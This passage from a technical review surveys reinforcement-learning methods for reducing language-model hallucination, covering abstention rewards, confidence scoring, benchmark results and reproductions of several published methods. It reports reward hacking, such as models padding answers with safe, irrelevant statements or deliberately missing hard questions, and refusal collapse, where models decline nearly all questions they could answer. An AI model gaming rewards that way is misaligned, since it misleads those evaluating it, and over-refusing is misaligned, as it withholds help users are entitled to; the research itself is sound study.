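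Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Each response had to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could measure the exact probability of answering. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

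In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. By the end, its median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still left many questions unanswered.

Another problem is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel out the size of the error penalty. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is an error with a penalty of λ. The average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the error's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of λ. A lone correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. So when answers are rare, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering is 50% instead of the intended 90%. Raising the penalty may therefore not make a model as careful as the break-even rule implies.

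TruthRL avoids this second problem because its penalty is already 1. Che and colleagues suggest that it also avoided the collapse because answering everything may not have lost points on its training data, especially with retrieved documents. The TruthRL figures partly support this. On CRAG with documents, the untrained Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones (48.8% against 43.5%), and training worked best there. But without documents, the untrained Qwen got only 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, and it did not collapse either. After training, it declined about two thirds of the CRAG questions and still got 24.9% right. The theory's conditions therefore seem to indicate a risk of collapse rather than a certainty, perhaps because a real model can separate easy questions from hard ones better than the simple gate. Che and colleagues also built their training mixtures so that answering everything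 would lose points, and they did not test refusals in free wording.

### Reporting confidence and deciding later

Their proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. After training, the developer shows an answer only if *c* exceeds the break-even threshold. The reward for each question is

α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

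where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on being correct. The squared term is the Brier score, and on average it is best when *c* equals the true chance of being right.

The weight α has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that accurately reports its chance *q* of being right earns 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) on average. That is 0.76 for a question it gets right 40% of the time, but 1 for a question it always gets wrong and answers with zero confidence. The model could therefore hack the reward by getting hard questions wrong on purpose. With α above 1, a better chance of being right always raises the reward.

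The experiments used an α of 2. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of the easier questions, up from 47%. A small probe on the model's internal activity measured this confidence, and Che and colleagues have not tested confidence expressed in words. Developers can change the threshold without retraining, so a medical service and a quiz game could use the same model with different levels of caution.

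All of these rewards judge an answer as a whole, so they suit short answers better than long texts.

### The same choice in deployed models

Commercial models also differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Like Kalai and colleagues, the firm reasoned that scoring without a penalty for errors encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. At the launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

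Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's two main scores besides accuracy. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining, so it corresponds to the three-valued reward. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer, not how often its answers are wrong.

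The table shows results from autumn 2026. The figures for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions | Net score |
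|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | between about 65 and 79% | 59% | about 12 to 21% | about 44 to 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects its accuracy rank, which Artificial Analysis puts second to Claude Fable 5.2. The Gemini models were run at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort. Effort can change the results considerably. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

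A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean many errors. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it has few such questions and gets the best net score. It answers about 21 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, and 7 points more incorrectly. It is the better choice unless an error does nearly three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

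Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 points more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also 13 points more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if an error does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Gemini 4 Argon gives about 2.5 points fewer wrong answers than Carbon but also 10 points fewer correct ones, so it is better than Carbon only if an error does more than about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

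On an earlier version of the benchmark, two models reached almost the same net score with very different accuracy and hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Argon had a net score of 42, with 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, while GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 43, with 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate. These figures are not comparable with the later ones because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy.

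Guessing less does not always reduce the number of correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra may have encoded more facts, which would offset any correct guesses lost by guessing less.

These results don't show how the companies trained their models. A low hallucination rate could come from a penalty for errors, examples of abstention in the fine-tuning data, or a model's better ability to recognize what it knows. The models also differ in size and pretraining. To measure the reward's effect, a developer would have to train the same model with different rewards, as in the TruthRL and KARL experiments, which used much smaller models.

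## Training on short, long and source-based answers together

A general assistant has to answer short questions, write long explanations and work with documents that users supply. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, trained two small reasoning models, each on all three tasks together. The models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, write out their working before they answer.

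### The training questions

The training data combined four kinds of question:

- Short factual questions from TriviaQA.
- Mathematics problems, a quarter of which have no answer.
- Long questions about a supplied text. The researchers chose 2,000 web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and had a language model write a question about each, such as a request for a summary or a comparison. A judge model checks the answer against the text, so this part trains faithfulness.
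- Long questions without a text. The researchers took TriviaQA questions that MiMo had answered correctly in some of eight attempts but not all, and had a language model make them open-ended. A question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon men's final, for example, becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain a nickname. The judge sees web pages on the subject but the model doesn't, so this part trains factuality.

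### Two rewards with different thresholds

For a short question, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer that the scoring program cannot read gets a penalty of 0.2. By the break-even rule, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right, so this reward allows a lot of guessing.

For a long answer, the reward is

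*C* − 0.2*F* − 0.2*D*

*C* is 1 if the judge finds every claim supported and 0 otherwise. *F* is 1 for garbled or repetitive text and 0 otherwise. *D*, which penalises thin answers, is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some additional information and 1 for one with only the bare minimum.

The penalty for bare answers is too small to offset the extra risk of error in rich ones. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A bare answer with three claims has no errors 86% of the time, and its average reward is 0.66 after the penalty. A rich answer with 15 claims has no errors only 46% of the time, so its average reward is 0.46. The rich answer has the higher average reward only when each claim has more than about a 98% chance of being right.

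Refusing may earn an even higher reward. A refusal contains no unsupported claim, and Wang and colleagues count it as correct when they test long answers. If the judge did the same in training, a refusal earned at least 0.8, and a rich answer had a higher expected reward only if it had more than an 80% chance of containing no error. The same model would then have learned to guess at short questions when it had only a 10% chance of being right, but to avoid long ones unless it was nearly sure that its whole answer was correct.

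### Results on short questions and mathematics

The researchers tried three ways of handling the model's reasoning. Checking all of it took much more computation and lowered accuracy on LongFact, perhaps because the judge marked tentative steps as false claims. They settled on having the model summarise its reasoning and then checking the summary. The results below are for that version, with wrong answers given as a share of all questions.

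| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After | MiMo-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 70.6% | 13.0% | 51.1% | 14.2% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 33.7% | 45.4% | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 65.9% | 28.9% | 61.5% | 27.9% |
| Unanswerable questions declined (Self-Aware) | 53.9% | 96.5% | 71.1% | 85.9% |
| Unanswerable mathematics declined (SUM) | 5.5% | 74.2% | 40.6% | 84.4% |
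| AIME 2024, correct | 62.5% | 62.5% | 49.2% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2025, correct | 50.0% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 52.5% |

On SimpleQA, training reduced Qwen's correct answers by 0.9 percentage points and its errors by 57.6, a worthwhile trade unless errors are considered almost harmless. But the trained model is useful for few of these questions, because it declined about 85% of them and got only 12% of its attempts right. Under the training reward, it scores 10.3 points per 100 questions, compared with 10 for a model that refused everything.

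On TriviaQA, both models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones after training. They had declined almost no questions before training, so the gain didn't come from guessing at questions they used to decline. Some of it may come from learning the expected wording, since the score requires a direct match with the reference answer and the training questions came from the same collection. Accuracy hardly changed on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data.

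AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. MiMo's score improved by 13 to 16 points, probably because the training included ordinary mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues write that Qwen's score declined notably, and suspect that their data were worse than Alibaba's. The decline they describe was in the version whose reasoning went unchecked, which fell to 55.0% and 43.3%. With summarised reasoning, Qwen's only loss was less than one problem.

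### Why caution came before correctness

MiMo's error rate on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, while its accuracy rose only slightly. Accuracy began to climb clearly only after the error rate levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model quickly learns to refuse but is slow to acquire knowledge or better reasoning.

The reward helps to explain this order. In a group of eight answers to one question, a refusal scores above the average if no answer is correct and below it if even one is. Both models got most questions wrong at the start, so refusing was the better response in many groups. If training divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, the small size of the 0.1 reward doesn't weaken this effect. "I don't know" is also the same response to every question, so what the model learns from one group carries over to the rest, unlike learning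 who won a tennis final.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a milder form of the same imbalance in a 3-billion-parameter model. Abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones improved together during reinforcement learning, but abstention improved much more, and responses became shorter.

MiMo and Qwen resumed learning after the early rise in refusals, unlike the models that Gao and colleagues saw collapse into refusing everything. The low reward for refusing probably helped, because a single correct answer in a group was enough to make training discourage refusal.

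### Fewer claims in long answers

FACTS Grounding measures faithfulness in long answers about a supplied document. The other two tests in the table measure factuality, on 100 prompts each. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims are calculated from the reported claim accuracy and claim count.

| Model and test | Claim accuracy | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
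| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 28.7 → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 89.9 → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 83.6 → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.1 → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 84.7 → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 85.2 → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

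Qwen's biographies halved in length without losing supported claims, because most of the removed content was false. On LongFact and FACTS Grounding, where the model was already fairly accurate, it lost about three supported claims for each unsupported claim it avoided. Recall Rewrite showed the same pattern, with more supported claims lost per unsupported claim avoided on the subjects the model knew better.

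The jump in claim accuracy to 75.7% is uncertain. The version of Qwen trained without checks on its reasoning had almost the same share of error-free biographies (44.0% against 44.2%), but a claim accuracy of only 52.2%. With 100 prompts, a few long answers can change claim accuracy considerably.

Qwen's share of error-free biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but a refusal counts as error-free. Human readers found that the trained Qwen refused about 30% of these requests. If all of those refusals counted as error-free, only about 14 of the 100 responses were biographies without errors. The readers found that MiMo refused about 20% of requests, yet only 10% of its responses counted as error-free. Either the refusal figure is for another version of the model, or some of the refusals also contained a false claim.

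Wang and colleagues take the refusals as a sign that caution learned from short questions had spread to long ones, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. They trained a model on prompts, only half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" where appropriate. When they tested it without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Caution that depends so much on an instruction seems unlikely to spread to a different kind of task, unless the biography prompts also included the instruction. The model could instead have learned to refuse directly from the long-answer reward, which may have been 0.8 for a refusal.

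### The price of restoring length

Wang and colleagues call the shortening reward hacking, and they tried two replacements for the penalty on thin answers. One rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the untrained model's, regardless of accuracy. This hardly raised the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones anyway.

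The other replacement rewarded answers for the number of claims they made relative to the untrained model's answer. Answers got longer late in training, but this variant had the lowest accuracy of the three on all three long-answer tests. That is unsurprising, because the term rewards claims whether or not they are true. Rewarding only supported claims doesn't guarantee detailed answers either, since detail also fell when *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced FactGRPO, which uses such a reward.

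Models that describe images show a similar trade-off. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods that reduce hallucination while the model generates text, without retraining it. With the model LLaVA-NeXT, the methods that invented fewer objects also tended to mention fewer of the objects in the picture (a correlation of 0.73 between the two rates). There were exceptions, including one method that lowered the share of sentences with an invented object from 33.0% to 30.0% and still named as many real objects as before.

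In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the Peking University and Xiaomi group tried to specify what a good answer should contain. Two language models each write a checklist of key points for a question, and a third merges them. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, once it covers them all, up to 0.2 more for optional points. The group trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with different combinations of this coverage score and an all-or-nothing score for support. Some versions added a preference score, which a judge awards when the model's answer beats one from the untrained model. The table shows the Llama model's results. The first three columns are averages over four tests of long answers, and the last is the share of creative-writing comparisons won against a fixed opponent.

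| Reward | Answers without an unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.4% |
| Support and checklist | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 2.8% |
| Support, checklist and preference | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |
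| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |

Rewarding the number of supported sentences again did little. The bonus was 0.1 × log(1 + *n*) for *n* supported sentences, so going from 10 to 20 added 0.06, while a single unsupported sentence reduced the reward by 1. The checklist worked much better. Half of the reward depended on how much of the checklist an answer covered, so an answer with one unsupported sentence could still receive up to 0.5. The model kept nearly all of the gain in support and covered more of the checklist than before training.

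This suggests that much of the lost detail is avoidable, at least for some models. Qwen gained less from the same combination. Its share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 25.8%, compared with 41.2% when the reward was for support only. The same models wrote the training and test checklists, so some of the better coverage may reflect familiarity with what such checklists contain.

The support-only reward probably reduced Qwen's coverage by less than the reported drop from 45.9% to 33.4%. Most of that drop comes from biographies written without a source, where the untrained model scored 39% and every trained version scored about 4% or 5%, even the one rewarded for coverage alone. This suggests that the untrained model's score is faulty. On the other three tests, coverage fell only from 48% to 43%.

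### The missing comparison

In all their 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of data types. They varied the treatment of reasoning, the refusal instruction, the penalty on answers with too little detail and the form of the accuracy score. Their study therefore shows that one model can improve on all four kinds of question at once, but not whether the mixture did better than separate training, whether training on short questions made long answers more accurate or merely shorter, or whether training with supplied texts helped the model recall facts without them.

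The follow-up is the closest thing to the missing comparison, because its training data contained no short or unanswerable questions. Under the support-only reward, Qwen still wrote about eight claims per biography when it had no source, and more than 99% of the biographies contained at least one unsupported sentence, so it had not learned to refuse. This is consistent with the earlier refusals having come from the short questions. But the follow-up also penalised very short answers, which would have discouraged refusals anyway. The researchers had added that penalty after the Llama model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps, which shows that training on long answers alone can produce evasion.

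### An all-or-nothing reward with limits on drift

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward but tried to preserve the model's other abilities. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real user requests that call for facts. For each response, a program retrieves passages from web pages collected beforehand, and a larger Qwen model checks whether the response contradicts them. The reward, which they call Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, is 1 if there are no contradictions and 0 otherwise. An invented detail can therefore pass if the retrieved passages don't mention it. Checking the whole response at once, instead of each claim separately, made training two to four times faster.

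Under this reward, an abstention earns 1, as much as a correct answer, so the break-even threshold is 100%. A model that maximised the reward alone could decline everything. What prevents this is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which Wang and colleagues had removed from their training. For a reward *r* and a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

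π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability. Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same, while errors all but vanish when β is as small as 0.001. If the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, declines 5% of the time and is wrong 75% of the time, the ideal result is 80% correct answers and 20% abstentions. If it is never right, it should always decline. Real training can't adjust each question separately, so it only approximates this.

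In one experiment, lowering the penalty strength β from 0.003 to 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers and a lower win rate on AlpacaEval. The second safeguard was to stop training if the score on any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. For biographies and WildHallucinations, it gives the percentage of claims that the evidence does not support. For PopQA (short questions about subjects of varying popularity) and GPQA (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science), it gives the percentage of questions answered wrongly. VeriScore here means a reward for the share of supported claims.

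| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 62.2 |

The smaller model changed in much the same way, with its general average falling from 58.7 before training to 58.2 after. The ten tests cover following instructions, knowledge, reasoning and programming. The largest difference was on AlpacaEval, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 before training, 53.9 after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 42.2 after training with VeriScore. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model had learned to write general statements that are hard to get wrong. The other rewards they tried, including a factuality rating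 from 0 to 10, also made answers less useful.

The general scores are not an independent test, because the researchers used the same ten benchmarks to decide when to stop training. The VeriScore model also lost 23% of its original AlpacaEval score, exceeding the 10% limit, so its training seems to have continued after the stopping rule should have ended it.

The biographies lost little correct information. Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the original claims were wrong, as with Qwen3-4B in the Peking University and Xiaomi study, so there were many errors to remove. Biographies of subjects the model knew better would be a harder test.

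Although the training requests were not short quiz questions, the model learned to decline those too when the prompt allowed it. On PopQA it declined 55% of the questions. Correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, and errors fell by 44 percentage points. The model had not lost the facts, since its accuracy when the prompt required a guess was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found good transfer from long answers to short ones, in this case for hallucination detectors. Detectors trained on long answers did nearly as well on short answers as detectors trained on short answers, while those trained on short answers did clearly worse on long ones.

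A later test gave much weaker results. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained Qwen3-8B with the all-or-nothing reward as a baseline for their own method. Factual precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% on biographies, though it rose by an average of 2.4 points over five sets of long answers. Chen and colleagues had raised precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. The reason for the gap is unclear, because the two groups used different judges and may have trained on different requests and for different lengths of time.

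### Separating exploration from the final answer

The method that Luo and colleagues propose, calibration-aware generation, lets a reasoning model explore uncertain facts while it thinks but keep them out of its answer. Suppose a model is asked about an obscure chemist. It may recall in its reasoning that the chemist worked on dyes, mark that step as reliable, guess at a birthplace, mark that step as unreliable, and mention only the dyes in its answer. The training data for this take four steps:

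1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to a question.
2. A checker searches the web for evidence and calculates the share of supported claims in each step of the reasoning.
3. A step gets the label "reliable" if that share reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" if it doesn't.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps.

The model then trains with SFT on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers for 5,000 questions. In a second stage, smaller models write their own responses, and a larger model trained the same way corrects their next-word probabilities.

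The break-even rule also applies to this threshold, but for single claims rather than whole answers. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results. A threshold of 0.4 implies that a false claim does only two thirds as much harm as a true one does good, and it allows a "reliable" step to contain more false claims than true ones. A cautious developer would set a higher threshold and accept shorter answers.

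The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of long-answer questions. Recall and F1 follow the F1@K method, with recall capped at 100%.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| Abstention | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| Labelled reasoning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| Labelled reasoning and correction by a larger model | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |

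Labelled reasoning raised precision by 10.6 points and lowered recall by 6.4. The second stage recovered more than half of the lost recall but lowered precision by about 1 point. The abstention method appears to perform very badly partly because this F1 score gives a refusal zero, whereas Wang and colleagues count a refusal as correct.

Both parts of the method contribute to F1. For Qwen3-14B on biographies, F1 was 54.7 with the full first stage, 48.1 without the reliability labels and 46.5 when the model kept its original answers. The labels also influence what the model writes, since answers became longer when the researchers switched unreliable labels to reliable ones and shorter when they did the opposite.

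The recall figures understate how much detail the answers lost. Answers became 56 to 63% shorter, while the reasoning shrank by only 3 to 13%. Yet recall for Qwen3-8B fell by less than 3 points after both stages. This is possible because the researchers set *K*, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, at the median across all models' answers, and claims beyond *K* don't count. If *K* is 12, an answer that drops from 25 supported claims to 12 keeps its full recall. If claims decreased in proportion to length, Qwen3-8B's answers lost more than half of their supported claims.

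## Five factuality methods tested on one benchmark

Most of the evidence for these training methods comes from the groups that designed them, and each group chose its own model, training data, judge and score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to remove these differences in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They rebuilt five methods in their original settings, then used each to train the same model and tested the resulting models in the same way. The five were FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO, FAITH and FLAME, which trains a model on its own answers to fact-seeking instructions and then on pairs of answers ranked by their share of correct claims.

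### FactAlign and KnowRL

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that uses individual responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs. The loss is 1 − σ(β[*r*(*y*) − *z*]) for a good response and 1 − σ(β[*z* − *r*(*y*)]) for a bad one, where *r*(*y*) is defined as in DPO and *z* is the model's average drift from its starting point. FactAlign labels a response good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. It also labels each sentence, calling it good only if the evidence supports every claim in it.

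The response label favours long answers. An answer with 50 claims, all supported, has an F1@100 of 67% and counts as bad, while one with 160 claims, 100 of them supported, scores 77% and counts as good. The sentence labels do penalise the longer answer's 60 unsupported claims. In Huang and Chen's tests, F1@100 for Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 61.7% to 86.5%. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. By these figures, supported claims per answer rose from about 52 to 108 and unsupported ones from about 15 to 28. Huang and Chen describe the effect as mainly more output at about the same precision.

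KnowRL is for short questions. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained reasoning models with GRPO and added up three rewards:

- Format: +1 if the response has separate reasoning and answer parts with the right tags, and −1 otherwise.
- Answer: +2 if it is correct, +1 if the model declines and −1 if it is wrong.
- Facts: the share of claims in the reasoning that an outside source supports, from 0 to 1.

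By the break-even rule, the answer reward favours answering only if the chance of being right is above (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The models in these experiments answered about 2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so declining was the better choice on nearly all of them.

In Ren and colleagues' test on 300 SimpleQA questions, training reduced the error rate of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got five questions right both before and after training. Without the reward for facts, the error rate after training was 60.7%, and on a Chinese version of the test it was lower without that reward (41.0% against 58.3%). When they changed the reward for declining to answer from +1 to −1, the error rate was 78.7%, about the same as before training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward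 for declining, and little from checking the reasoning.

### FactGRPO and its extra claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers, and Amatya and colleagues call the resulting method FactGRPO. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, the reward is

*S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*

where *J* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so there is no separate reward for detail.

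The first term still rises with the number of claims. At a precision of 80%, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, and one with 32 out of 40 scores 32/41, or 0.78. Adding easy claims has a much larger effect. An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 scores 5/11, or 0.45, and adding ten true statements raises that to 15/21, or 0.71. This gain of 0.26 is larger than the 0.1 the answer may lose from the judge if those statements are off topic.

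Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than *S*/(*T* + 1). The incentive to add safe, general statements is therefore strongest on subjects the model knows least about. Adding such statements to raise the reward is a form of reward hacking, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

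They then compared versions of the reward on six sets of long-answer prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
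| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that its answers contained a larger number of general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Precision and the number of supported claims can therefore both improve while the answers get worse. The relevance term raised the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than 2 points.

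### FAITH

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each training question six times. A question counts as known if at least one answer is right, and a second label records whether all six answers mean the same thing. Together, the labels give four "knowledge states", and a description of the question's state goes into the prompt. The model first learns to imitate the short reference answer through SFT, then trains with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. A separate model with access to Wikipedia passages corrects the final answers.

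The PPO reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus between −2 and +2 that depends on the question's knowledge state. Every answer to the same question gets the same bonus, so the bonus cannot favour one answer over another. A refusal earns no more than a wrong answer, and the reference answers contain no refusals, so nothing in this design teaches the model to abstain. However, one of the two scores that Dong and colleagues report gives credit for declining unknown questions.

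The other score, called precision, is the share of correct answers among known questions. Llama-3-8B averaged 61.5% over three test sets after ordinary SFT, 72.3% after FAITH's SFT, 73.8% after PPO and 74.3% with the Wikipedia corrections. Most of the reported gain comes from FAITH's SFT, which puts the knowledge state in the prompt.

### Repeating the original experiments

None of the five methods reproduced in full. The table compares changes under each method's own scoring because differences in the test sets and judges make the absolute numbers hard to compare.

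| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies, compared with the ordinary pipeline | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| | AlpacaEval wins against the ordinary pipeline | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, released Llama-3-8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| | F1@100, Gemma-2B trained again | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Attempted accuracy on SimpleQA, released model | 1.9 → 4.6% | 2.0 → 5.7% |
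| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9 → 47.1% | 35.8 → 36.9% |
| | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Precision gained in the PPO stage | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's gain in factuality but not its finding that the method preserves helpfulness. They had to replace the unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference.

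The two FactAlign results differ because the second training run left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mix in. Their own version without that data also failed to improve, losing 0.4 points, and often produced repetitive text. The gain therefore depends on both the general preference data and the factuality labels.

KnowRL looks like a success in the table, but the gain comes from answering far fewer questions. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model declined 93%, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two. Attempted accuracy nearly tripled because two out of 35 is a larger share than nine out of 449. (The published figures in the table are those that Amatya and colleagues cite. Ren and colleagues' main results give 2.1 and 2.8%.)

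In four of five new KnowRL training runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100% of the training questions, as the two-thirds threshold would predict. In the fifth, which combined an initial SFT stage with a low learning rate, the model refused only 0.2%, so it avoided collapsing into refusal but didn't learn to abstain. The SFT stage had already cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a set of 300 questions, so GRPO probably had too few refusals to reinforce.

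The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and its reward barely rose. The FAITH run had a reduced PPO stage and no Wikipedia corrections. FAITH almost never declined to answer, although it had classed 17 to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the test set.

### Short answers in the shared test

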